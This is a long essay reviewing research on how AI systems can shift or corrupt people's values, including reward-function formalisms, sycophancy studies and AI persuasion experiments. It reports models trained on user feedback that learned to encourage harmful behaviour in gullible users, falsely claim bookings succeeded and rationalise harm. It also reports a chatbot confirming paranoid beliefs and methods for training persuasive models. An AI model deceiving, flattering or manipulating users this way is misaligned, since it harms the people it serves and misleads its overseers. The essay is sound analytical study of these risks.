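Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to help them eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, they tell it to forget that and order a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to ask which request an aligned assistant should follow. The question becomes harder if the assistant caused the change of mind. If its training rewarded users' eventual satisfaction, it may have learned that easing people's health worries satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well.

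Researchers usually model an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action that moves the world from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the move. The agent tries to maximize the expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores a move from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world, so a person might score the same evening differently before and after their cognitive state changes. If no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

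In a made-up example, a video app chooses between two feeds to show a viewer for two evenings. The viewer rates an evening of the ordinary feed 5, and that feed doesn't change their taste. The other feed changes their taste after the first evening. They rate an evening of it 3 by their original taste and 9 by their changed taste.

| | By the original values | By the values held each evening | By the final values |
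|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Influencing feed | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The influence leaves the viewer 4 points worse off by the original values, 2 points better off by the values held each evening, and 8 points better off by the final values. People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the influence, so no further fact about the two evenings would settle the disagreement.

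The influence looks best under the final values partly because the viewer's original self gives the ordinary feed its 10, while the changed self gives the other feed its 18. Adding the scores also assumes that the two selves use the same scale. If the viewer has just become easier to please, a 9 from the changed self may not mean a better evening than a 5 from the original.

Companies already make this choice when they train AI systems, usually without noticing. Recommender systems that learn from clicks as they happen roughly use the values people hold at each moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come closer to using the final values, because an answer can flatter or mislead people before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy. Developers who model someone's preferences once and then train an AI to satisfy that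 model use the original values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. In the table, the ordinary feed represents what would happen without the AI, and the viewer's values would not have changed on their own.

| Standard | What the AI aims for | Feed it chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best score by the values held at each moment | Influencing | The AI gains by changing people into someone easier to satisfy. |
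| Final reward | The best score by the values held at the end | Influencing | Earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | The best score by the original values | Ordinary | It can entrench bad values. |
| Natural shifts reward | The best score by the values the person would have had without the AI | Ordinary | The AI can't help people improve on the way they would have changed anyway. |
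| Constrained real-time reward | The best real-time score that leaves the natural course of the person's values unchanged | Ordinary | It may leave the AI with almost nothing to do. |
| Myopic reward | The best score for the current step only | Ordinary | It permits influence that pays off at once, and it makes the AI less capable. |
| Privileged reward | The best score by values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the correct values. |
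| ParetoUD | An option that every possible self likes at least as much as having no AI, and that no other such option improves on for one self without costing another | Ordinary | Often only inaction qualifies. |

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI can still have reason to influence people when it serves their original values. Those values seem like the obvious choice because someone who holds them would reject the influencing feed, and an AI that ignores later values should have no reason to change them. But if someone already believes in conspiracy theories, the AI will keep them believing, and will even draw them back if they begin to doubt.

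An AI that serves a person's original values may also have to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Serving the values he would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

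Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the two-evening example, an AI that uses the values held at each moment has no reason to influence the viewer if it considers only the first evening, since 3 is less than 5. Over two evenings, influencing the viewer scores 2 points more, and each further evening adds 4 to that lead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with one irreversible change of values: if the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, influence will yield more reward over a long enough period. But a short horizon favors clickbait, which is attractive tonight and damages the viewer's trust later. An AI would have to look further ahead to detect that damage, so one that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time.

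ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits influence only if all the person's possible selves agree that they are at least as well off as they would be without the AI. The viewer's original self would lose 4 points, so ParetoUD rules out the influencing feed. The drawback is that any self can veto a change, even a self that most people would think is badly mistaken.

Suppose the man who despised immigrants would rate an evening of ordinary chat 5. He rates an evening of challenging conversation 3 while he is prejudiced and 9 after he reforms. These ratings are the same as in the video feed example, so any rule based only on the ratings must either allow both changes or forbid both. Yet most people would welcome the man's reform and have doubts about the viewer's new taste.

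Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples. In one, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is glad to be one. In the other, an AI nudges Diana to exercise, which she resents when she is tired but wants once she has energy. The same mathematical model describes both cases. Adding something important that the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true, might distinguish them. But designers would then have to identify and measure everything that matters for every kind of influence, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that they can.

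Their examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would in real products. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it, and they hope that AI assistants can make similarly acceptable trade-offs. That hope is reasonable for burgers and exercise, where friends have plenty of experience, but less reassuring for the unfamiliar situations that worry Dai.

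### Would they endorse it on reflection?

A natural test is to call a change in values a corruption if the person would reject it on careful reflection, and an improvement if they would endorse it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want AI developers to aim for changes in people's values that are "reflectively endorsed". They argue that preferences have layers, from momentary urges through goals and identity to abstract values, and that these can conflict. Reflection lets people take the deeper layers into account. The viewer may love the clips every evening and still wish, on reflection, that they had kept up with history.

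Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a social network could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approved of how they had changed. The answers may conflict even if they are honest. The viewer in the two-evening example would reject the influence beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The prejudiced man might do the same, so requiring approval both before and after could block his reform, while relying only on the later answer would allow any brainwashing that made people approve of it.

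Philosophers who favour reflection usually ask what a calm, impartial and fully informed version of the person would say, and some AI designs would have the system defer to an idealised person of roughly this kind. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed an early version of the idea, required his ideal observer to be omniscient. Nobody can interview such a person, so somebody has to predict the verdict, and the prediction may depend heavily on the predictor's own values.

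Whether the man who despised immigrants would endorse his reform depends on why he despised them. If he believed false things about crime, better information would probably lead him to endorse it. If he simply valued his own group and had no factual mistakes to correct, careful reflection might only make him a more consistent bigot. People who still want to call his reform an improvement need a moral standard that doesn't depend on him. Dai relied on something like this when he considered manipulating people whose values were very likely wrong. But those people could claim, with at least as much confidence, that his values were wrong.

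Reflection is also open to influence. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard the equivalent death rate. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers, and the order of hypothetical cases affects moral judgements. Making a choice can itself lead people to value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preferences were weak. An AI that helps someone reflect has to choose what to mention first and how to phrase it, so it could steer them to a conclusion without lying. It could also lead them there in small steps, each of which they endorse, even though they would have rejected the overall change at the start.

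The obvious fix, counting only reflection that is free from manipulation, is circular if manipulation is defined as whatever leads people to values they would reject on proper reflection. Kanwal and Tran list protection against manipulation as a requirement separate from reflective endorsement, so they need some other way to recognise manipulation.

People may be able to escape this circle by describing good conditions for reflection without mentioning manipulation, such as accurate information, plenty of time and critics whom the AI didn't choose. The philosopher Alan Strudler says that manipulation includes changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. A friend could therefore test for this kind of manipulation by explaining to the person exactly how the influence worked and seeing whether the change survives.

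The smoker would probably stay off cigarettes after learning that the chatbot chose the story for its emotional effect. The student should give up the moon-landing theory after learning that the chatbot selected the evidence to win a debate. The reformed man may be angry if he finds out that the grieving immigrant was invented, but he might keep his new values for reasons he has since found for himself. The test is least helpful for the video app. Many people know that such apps try to hold their attention and enjoy them anyway. The viewer may hear the full explanation and not care, either because the new taste is harmless or because they now judge by that taste.

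Even under good conditions for reflection, people with different starting points may end up with different values. That needn't matter if corruption is defined separately for each person. But it is a problem if the same person could end up with different values depending on which book they read first, because then there may be no single answer to what they would endorse. A cautious approach would call a change a corruption only if the person would reject it on every reasonable path of reflection. Severe addiction and deep delusion would probably count as corruption, but many changes of taste, politics and religion would be left undecided.

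An AI can't avoid influencing people in those undecided cases. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to say one first, and an assistant has to put its points in some order. Some defenders of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented that steer people's decisions) conclude from this that deliberately choosing the order isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train, who can't help bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

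## How helpful AI can corrupt its own users' values

An assistant that can't avoid influencing people might change their values for the worse even while trying to help them. Dai describes four ways this could happen. AI might give people power faster than they learn to handle it, or offer them things that some part of their motivation can't resist. It might search for whatever they like best and hit on a weak point in their values. Or it might sincerely offer them a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

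Dai grants that some of this would happen without AI, since people invent new technologies and addictions anyway. He expects AI to make things worse by speeding up those inventions more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots that flatter people or do their thinking for them. A finding supports Dai's claim only if people's judgement suffers even though the AI was doing what they wanted. A chatbot that flatters its users may just be badly aligned. If a company trains a model to win approval and the model learns to flatter, that shows alignment is difficult, but not that successful alignment would be insufficient.

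### Power that outruns experience

Suppose the owner of a small haulage firm asks an AI to grow her business, and it does so legally and very well. Within two years she has gone from 12 employees to 9,000 and owns most of the rented houses in her town. She has always thought of herself as fair. With 12 drivers, being fair meant knowing whose child was ill and lending money to anyone who was short before payday. A driver who thought she was being unfair would tell her so in the yard.

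None of these habits helps her judge what a fair rent is for a whole town. She asks the AI for options, picks one that looks reasonable and never meets the people it affects. When tenants complain, she has the AI draft a courteous reply. After a few years she thinks of complaints as a problem to manage and, if asked, would say she had become more realistic. The AI followed all her instructions and had no aims of its own.

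This can happen even if she doesn't have a bad character. Her old idea of fairness has stopped giving clear answers, much as intuitions about killing did in Dai's computer game, and she has let convenience decide instead. The speed matters because people who gain power slowly usually have to get past others who can object. A politician who starts on the local council makes smaller mistakes first and can be voted out for them. In most large organisations, employees also sometimes argue with an order or refuse to carry it out, and AI could weaken that check too.

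There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. The experiments on power and cheating were too short for anyone to outgrow their old habits.

Sharma and colleagues were looking for people who treated Claude as an authority, but their classifier also picked out users who did the reverse, making Claude call them "Master" and follow scripts for an obedient servant. This was the second most common pattern in the 539 conversations they examined. They suggest that it might inflate users' sense of their own authority, but they have no evidence that it does. Someone who enjoys ordering a chatbot around may still be considerate to other people.

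### Options that are hard to resist

A man moves to a new city for a job and knows nobody there. He asks an AI for a story game to fill his evenings, with characters who remember him. Each night it asks what he enjoyed and adjusts the next episode. Its suggestions to take a break annoy him, so he asks it to stop making them, and it does. He wants a character who understands him, and it writes one who is never tired, busy or in a bad mood. Three months later a colleague invites him to dinner, but he would rather stay in.

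At this point he may only have a habit he dislikes, like a smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes. His values start to change when he has to explain the habit to himself, perhaps by deciding that friends are too demanding and that he was never really sociable. Dai compares the danger to a more powerful form of addiction to video games and social media. Unlike a game studio, which has to design for millions of players, the AI can, with the man's help, fit its story to his particular loneliness.

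Some Claude users already describe something similar. Sharma and colleagues found people who had built long romantic relationships with the assistant, with anniversaries, shared histories and "memory files" that preserved the partner's identity from one conversation to the next. In one group of such conversations, more than half of the users said the relationship was real and not role play. Other people asked Claude whether they should shower or eat first, and were distressed about running out of messages. Among strongly attached users, Claude's most common role was as a substitute for a therapist.

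It is hard to tell how much of this dependence the AI caused. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals, which may be why they turned to Claude. Such users could be better off with a chatbot than without one.

Randomised trials deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds or amounts of AI use. Sharma and colleagues mention two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, on the effects of sustained interaction with AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being, although Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice. Finding no benefit doesn't show harm, let alone a change in values, but it is some evidence against the idea that people keep returning because the conversations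 are good for them.

Whether the AI in the story game was aligned depends partly on whom it served. If the company had trained it to maximise the hours people spend with it, it might be aligned with the company but not with the man, which would be a familiar conflict of interest. The case supports Dai only if the company has no such motive and the man simply keeps asking for a slightly better evening. Nobody then wants him to lose his friends, but an AI that took each request at face value would still help him lose them. An AI that asked what he hoped his life in the new city would be like might not.

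China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Beforehand, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents, according to the *South China Morning Post*. Rules like these can clearly cover invented companions like the one in the story game. They can do less about dependence in general if they don't also cover ordinary assistants, because most of the attachment that Sharma and colleagues saw was to Claude itself rather than to a character the user had made up.

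### Searching for what people like

A retired teacher wants to give away part of her savings and asks an AI to find the project she would feel best about supporting. It writes descriptions of thousands of real projects, shows her a few dozen, and uses her reactions to predict how she would feel about the rest. The top-ranked project pays for one named girl's schooling and sends a weekly video of her progress. The teacher has never felt so sure about a gift. But making the videos uses up most of the money, and a vaccination project that would have helped hundreds of children ranked near the bottom. If she keeps choosing gifts this way, she may come to care more about feeling close to someone than about how much good she does.

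The AI told no lies and gave her what she asked for. The problem was that it tried so many descriptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one description in 10,000 exploits a weak point in her judgement, so that she would rate it above all the others however little good the project did. If the AI tries 10 descriptions, the chance that it finds a weak point is about 0.1 per cent. If it tries 50,000, the chance is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.9999^50,000), even though her judgement is no worse than before.

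Training an AI on people's ratings is also a search for what people like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this search can lead to. They had a small Meta language model that had already had safety training talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they didn't, and repeated the process several times.

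In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the model could see the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

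Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2 per cent of the therapy users approved. The model learned to identify these users from what they revealed about themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved well with everyone else. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

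The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful therapy, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. When a second AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about its success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

These results come from simulated users, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to be gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people who give bad feedback might be harder to identify. But Williams and colleagues found that the targeting continued when they stopped telling the model outright that these users were gullible, and that larger models from Google also learned harmful behaviour from such feedback.

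A chatbot that lies about a booking isn't trying to do what its user wants, so the experiments show how alignment can fail rather than how an aligned AI can harm people. The difference can be hard to see from outside. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a person reading it could easily take the model for a well-meaning helper that had made a mistake.

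OpenAI made a milder version of this error with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

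Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

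OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so the update was misaligned by the company's own standard. The trial before the release is more relevant to Dai's claim. Ordinary users preferred the update, while a few people whose job was to judge the model's manner had noticed that something was wrong. A developer who sincerely wants to give users what they want can be misled by asking them. However, OpenAI's account doesn't include how strongly users preferred the update, and the company was explaining its own mistake.

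### Bad arguments in good faith

A woman is deciding whether to keep visiting her father, who was often cruel to her when she was a child and is now ill. She asks an AI for its best-reasoned answer, and it tries to find the right one. It starts from her existing belief that nobody owes a debt they never agreed to. Children don't agree to be born or brought up, so it concludes that she owes her father nothing. She can't find a mistake in the argument, so she stops visiting and is relieved. Over the next few years she applies the same argument to her brother, then her neighbours, and finally anyone who needs help she hasn't promised to give.

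The first step is mistaken. Most people think that a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if they never agreed to help. Neither the woman nor the AI thought of this exception. Other reasons may have justified her decision to stop visiting her father. The harm came from accepting a general principle because it settled a painful case.

Learning how a trick worked might protect someone whom a friend had tricked, but explaining the AI's influence wouldn't protect the user, because nothing was hidden. She could reread the whole argument and find it just as convincing. The AI could also mislead her without having a motive to. If it learned to reason partly from arguments that people found convincing, it may be better at producing convincing arguments than at telling which ones are sound.

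No experiment has tested quite this, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a related case, in which people ask AI about their quarrels. They first tested 11 language models and found that the models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also approved of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, in 47 per cent of the cases where they gave a clear verdict.

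Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases, about as often as a coin toss would have. This shows that the models were poor guides to what the forum thought, but it doesn't by itself show that they were flattering anyone.

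The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. In two studies, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people whose adviser took their side felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined dilemmas and 1.0 in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points in the same three studies. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those whose adviser took their side apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

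Whether the reply's tone was warm and human or cold made no detectable difference to these judgements. It also didn't matter whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI, even though participants trusted the AI less. If these findings hold more widely, rules that make chatbots sound less human or disclose that they are machines will do little to reduce this kind of influence.

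Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they told one version of the AI in the live study to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, rather than asking either for its honest opinion. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the scolding rather than the flattery. The study had no neutral adviser for comparison, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The experiments show that one conversation can change people's moral judgement of their own conduct a fair amount, but not how an adviser with good intentions would affect it.

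Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones, and in two of the three studies they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the flattering AI for similar advice. They often called it fair, honest or objective, and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had the critical AI. In one study, flattery had more effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. An aligned AI that deserved its reputation for objectivity might therefore do more damage with a sincere mistake than an obvious flatterer could.

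False beliefs can also build up without any single persuasive argument. Sharma and colleagues describe people who told Claude they suspected someone was watching them and asked whether they were crazy. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. When they returned with a larger conspiracy theory, Claude confirmed that too. It told other users that they were prophets or cosmic warriors. In most conversations with a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on.

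The researchers saw signs that a user had adopted a false belief in about 5 in 10,000 conversations. Some of these users ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. It would be odd to call Claude aligned in such cases, because a frightened person who asks whether they are crazy is asking for an honest answer, and Claude didn't give one.

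### What people ask for

Dai's claim gets more support from conversations in which Claude did roughly what people asked. Sharma and colleagues examined about 7,900 conversations in which users relied on Claude for moral judgements to a moderate or severe degree. Nearly all of these users asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether their partner was abusive, and they rarely argued with the answer. In about 13,200 other cases, people handed over decisions or actions that depended on their values, and Claude most often responded with a complete script. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying.

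About one conversation in 5,500 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values and regretted it, such as an admission that they should have trusted their intuition. Claude gave these users what they asked for, but that counts as alignment only if what matters is what a user wants in the moment. A thoughtful human assistant might have asked a user whether they were sure before writing a message to end a relationship.

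In their main sample, the researchers confirmed no cases of distorted value judgement. They could confirm a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have really changed is unlikely to do that, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence about whether any occurred. The data do contain false beliefs and regretted messages, but no clear example of the corruption of values that worries Dai most.

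These kinds of reliance may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew, rising sharply around June 2025. People were discussing more personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New versions of Claude released around then may have contributed. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

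Instead of training directly on users' ratings, many developers use a preference model, a separate AI that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest barely changed how often the assistant took over the user's judgement. The AI that graded the answers was inconsistent, and sometimes failed a piece of advice but passed the same advice when it ended with a phrase like "but you know best". Still, the result suggests that training for general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness doesn't reliably protect people's judgement, at least when the training relies largely on what people prefer at the time.

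Asking for a verdict is sometimes reasonable. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that users' approval could reflect a lasting desire to defer rather than a passing weakness. Someone who hates writing difficult messages might decide after careful thought that they want an AI to write them. Another person might make the same request on a bad evening and regret it the next day. Their transcripts could be identical, so an AI that sees only one conversation may be unable to tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as friends do, or remember what users have said about their values. That would help the second person, provided the assistant didn't help create the values it remembers.

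## Deliberate manipulation of people by other parties' AI

Dai's second problem concerns people who set out to change the user's values, which nobody did in the cases so far. He expects a world of many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Each owner could gain by using AI to change what other people value, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.

Suppose Bob owns a wood and plans to leave it to a wildlife charity. Alice wants to buy it for a holiday park, so she has her AI write to him. Over a year of friendly messages, the AI mentions the charity's past mistakes, asks about his daughter's debts and tells him about people who regretted putting a cause before their family. Nearly everything it says is true. Bob comes to think he was sentimental about the wood, and he sells it. Alice's AI did what she wanted throughout, and Bob would say he made up his own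 mind.

### Why attack may be easier than defence

Alice's AI can easily tell whether it is succeeding. Bob either sells or doesn't, and before he decides, the AI can ask how he feels about selling and keep using whatever makes him more willing. For this reason Dai calls manipulation a straightforward optimisation problem. A developer could score thousands of conversations by how much each person's view shifted, then train an AI to do more of what worked.

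*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, suggests that developers could train language models to persuade by scoring their messages on clicks or agreement in conversation. Advertisers already choose slogans in much the same way. Language models' judgements of what is persuasive match people's fairly well, so much of the training might not need human targets. Such training could also produce arguments that work for reasons the developers don't understand.

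Bob's own AI has no such score. It should stop messages that manipulate him and pass on messages that inform him, but either kind can change his mind. If he keeps the wood, the AI may have protected him, or it may have hidden a good reason to sell. To train it, a developer would need many correctly labeled past cases, but people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion, since someone can build a case by choosing which facts to mention.

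Bob could also refuse to hear from anyone, even his friends, since they might be passing on what some AI had told them. Dai rejects this defence because people need contact with others to develop morally.

Dai also thinks people with simple goals have an advantage over people with complex values and moral doubts. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god, and is sure of it, can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind, and by their own standards they lose nothing. Bob isn't sure what he owes to the birds, his daughter or people who aren't born yet, so he wants to hear good arguments. But Alice can use any channel he leaves open for them to manipulate him.

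This second asymmetry seems less secure than the first, because the believer still needs accurate information about the world. A believer who blocks every unwelcome message may not find out that a fraudster is running their church. But the believer can, at least roughly, let in facts and keep out moral arguments, while Bob needs both.

Shah asked why Dai singled out the corruption of values, when competing AIs could do harm in many other ways, such as an arms race. He thought avoiding a world of competing AIs was more important, though he admitted this looked particularly difficult. Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging into one system that serves all their owners. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If people with simple goals had already won over much of the population,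 the merged AI would mostly serve those goals.

### Knowing what people want and knowing their weaknesses

How much Alice's AI can do to Bob depends on what it knows about him. If it knew only that he loved wildlife, it would have to offer him something for wildlife, such as a larger wood elsewhere. But if it knew only that he gives in when he feels ungrateful, it would have to make him feel that way, and he would get nothing in return. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI with its own goals must offer people a decent trade if it knows only their preferences, and must exploit them if it knows only their irrationalities.

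It is hard to teach an AI what people want without also teaching it what mistakes they make. Gorman and Armstrong write R for a person's preferences, p for the way the person turns preferences into choices, mistakes included, and π for the resulting behaviour. An AI that watches someone buy lottery tickets observes only π. The person may enjoy the thrill or may misjudge the odds, so many combinations of R and p fit the same behaviour. In terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, H(R, p) > H(π). Developers therefore have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Knowing someone's preferences also gives an AI some power over them, because it can then predict much of their behaviour.

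Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated app that picks one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five numbers describe what a user enjoys, and five more describe their susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, then the chance that the user finishes the video is

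e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The user benefits only from how well a video matches their preferences. A video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² points to them, where zero is the value of doing something else. Suppose one video suits the user's tastes (Δ_R² = 0.05) but its tricks don't work well on them (Δ_p² = 0.5). It is worth 5 points to them, and they have a 58 per cent chance of finishing it. Another video suits them less (Δ_R² = 0.2), but its tricks work well on them (Δ_p² = 0.05). They lose 10 points by watching it, but they have a 78 per cent chance of finishing it, so the app will choose it.

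The simulation had 150 users and a choice of 1,000 videos a day. An app with information on both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, and they lost about 2.4 points per video on average. An aligned app, which always showed the video that best fitted the user's preferences, got them to finish only 46 per cent, but they gained about 3 points per video.

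The app that started out knowing only users' preferences did less harm than the other unaligned apps, but it still left users worse off. It offered them a poor trade, since its videos were tolerable but not as good as whatever else they might have done. The trade then got worse as the app learned users' weaknesses from what they watched. These results follow from the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they are weak evidence of how much real apps exploit people. But they do suggest a limit to Barnett's hope that trade with AIs could be enough for people to do well, because trade protects people only while it is easier to offer them something they value than to exploit them.

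### Copying the other side's strategy

If people held most of the world's resources and had capable, aligned AIs, they might be able to match whatever unaligned AIs did. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain similar "flexible influence", such as money and control, which they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. If an unaligned AI makes money by building solar farms, people can tell their own AIs to build solar farms too. They could then keep roughly their share of influence and take their time deciding how to use it.

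Christiano wanted to use the assumption in arguments that an alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome, and he didn't claim to have proved it. Dai pointed out that such an argument also depends on flexible influence being enough to get people most of what they really want.

People may be unable to copy an unaligned AI's use of persuasion, because the AI could talk them out of their values but they probably couldn't talk it out of its goals. People could try to win each other back, though some values are easier to argue for than others. Simple goals have further advantages because it is easier to check whether an AI or institution is pursuing them, and easier for many people to coordinate around them.

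Even a small imbalance could matter over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year rivals persuade 3 per cent of the remaining holders of resources to serve the rivals' goals, and nobody wins them back. After about 23 years, half of those resources would be working for the rivals without any theft.

Dai mainly objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that respects those mistakes because it is corrigible will do much worse than one that understands its user's real goals, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which people then can't knowingly copy.

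Christiano replied that he had in mind broader instructions than "Start a car company", closer to asking an AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. The AI would act on what the user would prefer on reflection, and would know as much as unaligned AIs about which resources are useful. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI would be safe and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano granted that his terms were confusing but doubted that they hid an important problem.

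Christiano's reply deals better with threats to Bob's business than with persuasion. An AI can work out that Bob would want to keep control of his company even if he doesn't understand the threat to it. But if Alice has already changed what Bob would say on reflection, an AI that goes by his reflection will protect the change, unless it works out what he would have thought without her influence. Christiano also worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he counted this as another way the assumption could fail.

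### How persuasive AI is

Experiments can partly answer whether rivals could persuade people on this scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

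A conversation with a model moved people's views by 9.4 points in the average condition. It was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The study also tested something close to Dai's claim that an easy measure of success makes manipulation easy to train. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. They then had chatbots draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. So someone with little money could train a persuasive AI and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.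 But the same method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, which suggests that the easy gains may run out.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of apparent facts. Models instructed to do this were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Targeting each person's weak points contributed little, since giving the models information about the participant added less than 1 point, whichever way the researchers did it.

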